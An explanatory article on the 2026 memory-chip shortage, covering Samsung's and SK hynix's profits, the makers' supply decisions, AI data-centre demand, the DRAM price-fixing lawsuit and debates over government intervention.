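Samsung makes memory and needs it for its own phones, tablets and televisions. Its device division's revenue rose 8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but the division lost 0.8 trillion won, after earning 3.5 trillion won a year earlier. Over the first nine months of the year, the division's revenue grew by more than 9 trillion won while its operating profit fell by about 10 trillion, according to 전 (2026), in *매출 9조 늘고 영업익 10조 줄었다...노태문 DX의 9개월*.

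박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*, lists raw materials and shipping, along with memory, as causes of the loss at Samsung's DX division. Phones and network equipment together lost 0.6 trillion won, even though the new folding phones sold well. Some reports attribute that entire loss to phones, but Samsung does not publish a separate profit figure for them. The group that includes televisions and home appliances lost the other 0.2 trillion won, and demand for televisions had also weakened.

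The chip division's quarterly profit rose by about 99.5 trillion won from a year earlier, 23 times the 4.3 trillion won fall in the device division's result. 고 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 107조 벌었는데···이익 99% 반도체 쏠림* that memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of the chip division's revenue, while the division's logic chips and contract manufacturing lost money.

Samsung could improve its phone business's reported results by selling it cheap chips, but the company as a whole would earn no more. At Team Group's September price, the 12 gigabytes of DRAM in a phone would sell for about $288. If production costs are 13 percent of that, as at Micron, the memory costs Samsung about $37 to make. If Samsung charged its phone business $37, it would give up the $251 profit it might have made by selling the memory to a cloud company. Phone memory has its own price, so these figures are only illustrative, but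 the device division's losses suggest that it pays close to the market price.

### Whether the makers could have eased the shortage

Critics accuse the makers of profiting from a shortage they could end. SK hynix replies that supply will stay short until 2030 because new production processes are getting harder and new plants take a long time to build (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*). According to 董, its managers also told investors that more investment and factories do not mean more supply, because HBM takes up more capacity and newer processes add fewer bits than earlier ones did.

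That is true of each wafer, but building another plant still increases the number produced. SK hynix evidently agrees, since it plans to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026, open the first plant at its new site in Yongin and spend much more on equipment and buildings in 2027.

The makers' other defence is that they lost heavily in the last glut. SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion. Those losses explain why the makers were cautious in 2024 and 2025, but much less of what they do now. At the latest quarter's rate of profit, SK hynix earns back its 2023 loss in nine days and Samsung's chip division in 13.

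Money is not holding back construction either. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026, Nam reports, and Samsung plans to return up to 110 trillion. SK hynix said in 2024 that its M15X plant would cost more than 20 trillion won, so the company's payout could fund several such plants. But those plants would not produce much before 2028 or 2029. The makers might have prevented the shortage with different decisions in 2023 and 2024, when few people expected demand on this scale.

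A large maker also has a reason to limit output that is unrelated to past losses. Suppose again that a 10 percent price rise cuts orders by about 2 percent. If a maker with 30 percent of the market produces 10 percent more, world supply grows by 3 percent and the price falls by about 14 percent. The maker sells more chips, but its revenue drops by 5 percent.

If a maker with 5 percent of the market produces 10 percent more, the price falls by only 2.5 percent and the maker's revenue rises by 7 percent. On these invented figures, a small maker such as CXMT gains revenue by expanding, while Samsung would lose revenue by doing the same, even if Samsung never coordinates with a competitor. A large maker's incentive to hold back production is weaker over several years, because buyers find ways to use less memory and competitors win the customers it turns away.

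### Micron's hint about Apple

In June 2026 Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, hinted that customers' tough bargaining had contributed to the shortage. The argument is that customers who force prices down during a glut leave memory makers with too little profit to build new plants. Sadana named nobody, but a MacRumors report that Tsai quotes took the remark to mean Apple.

A plant that a memory maker cancelled or delayed in the slump of 2023 might have opened in 2025 or 2026, when it would have helped. The technology writer M.G. Siegler points out in Tsai's collection that Apple's size had also long allowed it to dictate terms to suppliers.

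But Apple could get very low prices in 2023 only because memory makers had chips they could not sell. A glut lowers prices for all customers, and hard bargaining affects who gets the biggest discount. If Apple had paid more, Micron would have had more cash but no more reason to expect the later surge in server orders, which forecasters were still underestimating in October 2025.

Micron also stood to gain from the argument that low prices caused the shortage. It had just told investors about its five-year agreements with price floors, and customers who accept the argument may be more willing to sign one.

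### AI companies' orders and Musk's complaint

Others blame the companies building AI data centres, whose orders are the most direct cause of the shortage. SK hynix expects those orders to keep growing. According to 董, it told investors that cloud companies' capital spending would rise by more than 60 percent in 2027 and DRAM demand by around 25 percent.

The cloud companies bought chips that the makers were willing to sell, and they are short of memory too. Some large customers are reportedly switching from 12-layer to eight-layer HBM stacks, which SK hynix's managers described as a way to build more AI processors from a limited supply. The criticism is fairer when companies buy more than they can use, as American cloud companies did in the second quarter of 2026, when PC and phone makers were already struggling to afford memory.

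In October, Elon Musk criticised Samsung and SK hynix for their memory prices. Musk is a large customer who had tried to secure a supply agreement with Samsung, so lower prices would benefit his companies. Jim Handy replied that the first buyers would take all the cheap chips. If Samsung sold a $48 chip for $24, a trader could resell it for $48, and the person who needed the chip would save nothing.

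Memory makers could still charge selected customers less, as Micron does under its price ceilings, but they could not offer everyone a low price without rationing chips.

Samsung's chip chief, Jun Young-hyun, told employees at the end of October that they must never use the boom to make unreasonable demands of customers or flaunt a stronger position (황 (2026), in *삼성전자 57주년⋯DS '호황 경계'·DX 'AI 혁신' 강조 [종합]*). He was addressing how staff treat customers, not what Samsung charges them.

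### What a price-fixing case has to show

A company in the United States can legally charge a high price or match a competitor's. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements between companies to restrain trade. If Micron reads that Samsung has raised its price by 10 percent and does the same, neither company has broken the law. But both have committed a crime if a Samsung manager first phoned a Micron manager and they agreed on the increase.

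Three companies selling nearly identical chips can arrive at similar prices just by watching each other, so plaintiffs need more evidence than parallel prices. American lawyers call this extra evidence "plus factors". Examples are secret meetings, exchanges of price plans, or a decision that would have cost a company money unless its competitors did the same. Such a decision may be hard to find in the memory market because, in the example above, the largest makers gain from limiting their output even when they act alone.

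US prosecutors did find an agreement among DRAM makers two decades ago. Managers had discussed and fixed the prices they charged Dell, Apple and other computer makers between 1999 and 2002. Four companies pleaded guilty between 2004 and 2006:

| Company | Fine |
|---|---|
| Samsung | $300 million |
| Hynix, now SK hynix | $185 million |
| Infineon (Germany) | $160 million |
| Elpida (Japan), which Micron later bought | $84 million |

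Several managers went to prison. Micron had also taken part, but it cooperated with prosecutors and paid no fine. In 2010 the European Commission fined DRAM makers a further €331 million over the same cartel but exempted Micron for reporting it.

The old case shows that these companies were once willing to fix prices, which is a reason to look closely at them now, but it is little evidence of whether they did so in 2025 or 2026. *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026) reports that federal courts have twice declined since that case to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts. One of those suits concerned the price rises of 2016 and 2017. The plaintiffs cited the makers' slow growth in supply and their public remarks about it, but a federal appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal in 2022.

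### The lawsuit of 2026

In late June 2026, plaintiffs filed a class action in California against Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. They allege that the three makers restricted the supply of DDR3 and DDR4, older types of DRAM (James (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing*). The makers' shift to HBM is central to the complaint, and the plaintiffs call the shift an excuse for keeping the output of ordinary DRAM artificially low (Saleem (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix, And Micron Now Face A US Federal Class-Action Lawsuit*).

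The production figures help the plaintiffs somewhat, because the shift to HBM in 2026 was too small to explain the shortage by itself. If the makers say HBM left them no capacity for other chips, the plaintiffs can ask where the rest of the capacity went. But the makers have a good answer, because much of it went into server modules, for which cloud companies were paying very high prices.

DDR4 is harder for the makers to explain. In September 2026 it sold for more per gigabit than DDR5, so one might have expected a company acting alone to produce more of it. But a wafer of DDR4 holds fewer gigabits, so a wafer of DDR5 can still bring in more money. The makers had also planned to retire DDR4 long before its price rose, and restarting a production line for an ageing product is risky.

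The large changes in market share are some evidence against a cartel. Companies that fix prices usually try to keep their shares stable, since a member that loses sales has a reason to break the agreement. SK hynix lost more than a third of its share of DRAM revenue in a year before regaining some of it. The evidence is weak because these shares also depend on how much HBM each company sells.

By mid-November, a California judge had refused to dismiss the suit (TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring*). The judge found collusion plausible after a 500 percent price surge and compared the chipmakers to "hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*. The plaintiffs have got further than those in the suit over 2016 and 2017.

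The ruling lets the case proceed without deciding whether the makers fixed prices. When a defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and considers only whether they make an agreement to fix prices plausible. The plaintiffs can now demand internal emails, price plans and records of contacts between the companies. If these contain no evidence of an agreement, the makers can ask the judge to end the case before trial.

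People who bought a laptop or console face a further obstacle because *Illinois Brick*, a 1977 Supreme Court decision, usually allows only those who bought directly from a cartel to claim damages under federal law. Someone who bought a MacBook from Apple or a shop would have to rely on state laws such as California's and show how much of any overcharge was passed on in the laptop's price. To work that out, a court would need the confidential prices Apple paid for memory.

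### SEMI's warning against intervention

A lawsuit may take years, so some American companies have asked the government for help. In early July 2026 the semiconductor trade group SEMI warned the Trump administration not to steer memory prices or production. "Interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions risk prolonging the demand downturn," it wrote (Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). SEMI wanted the government to extend tax breaks for American production, give consumers tax credits towards phones and laptops, and leave companies free to sign long-term supply deals.

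SEMI has a point about price caps. A cap would not produce more chips, so someone would still have to decide which buyers go without. An American cap could also lead Samsung and SK hynix, which make their DRAM in Asia, to sell more of it in other countries. And investors might put less money into new plants if they expected governments to limit their profits in booms without covering their losses in slumps.

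The makers' current margins weaken that last argument. At Micron's gross margin, a chip that sells for $48 costs about $6 to make. If a government capped its price at $24, the margin would still be 74 percent, well above the margin of about 62 percent that Micron earned at its previous peak. A cap at that level would leave plenty of profit to pay for new plants, though it would not solve the rationing problem.

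A government could instead reserve some output for cars, medical devices or cheap computers. This would help those buyers quickly but leave less for data centres. SEMI objects to distorting the market, but whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a country values faster AI construction over affordable laptops, and on whether officials can tell which buyers need the chips most. The US government could order Micron to reserve chips far more easily than it could Samsung.

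SEMI's own proposals would distort the market too. If the government gave every laptop buyer a $100 tax credit, laptop makers could afford to bid more for memory, and much of the money would end up with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. A credit only for schools or poorer households would at least help those the shortage has hurt most.

The tax breaks would come too late to ease this shortage. Congress had already raised the tax credit for American chip plants from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. A company with an operating margin of 80 percent would probably build new plants without a larger credit, but a larger credit might persuade it to build them in Idaho rather than South Korea.

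Other governments were subsidising chip production before the shortage began. South Korea raised its tax credit for large chipmakers' investments to 20 percent in 2025. It has little reason to hold memory prices down, since Samsung and SK hynix made 191 trillion won in operating profit in three months, about a quarter of the national government's budget for 2026. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 is meant to attract €43 billion of investment, but Europe has no large DRAM maker that could expand.

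China has the most to offer other buyers because CXMT makes mostly conventional DRAM and has a reason to expand. A Chinese state fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) for the country's chip industry in 2024. The main obstacle to expansion is limited access to foreign manufacturing equipment, which the United States restricts on national security grounds. Loosening those restrictions might help laptop buyers more than a price cap, but it would also strengthen an industry that the US government has spent years trying to hold back.
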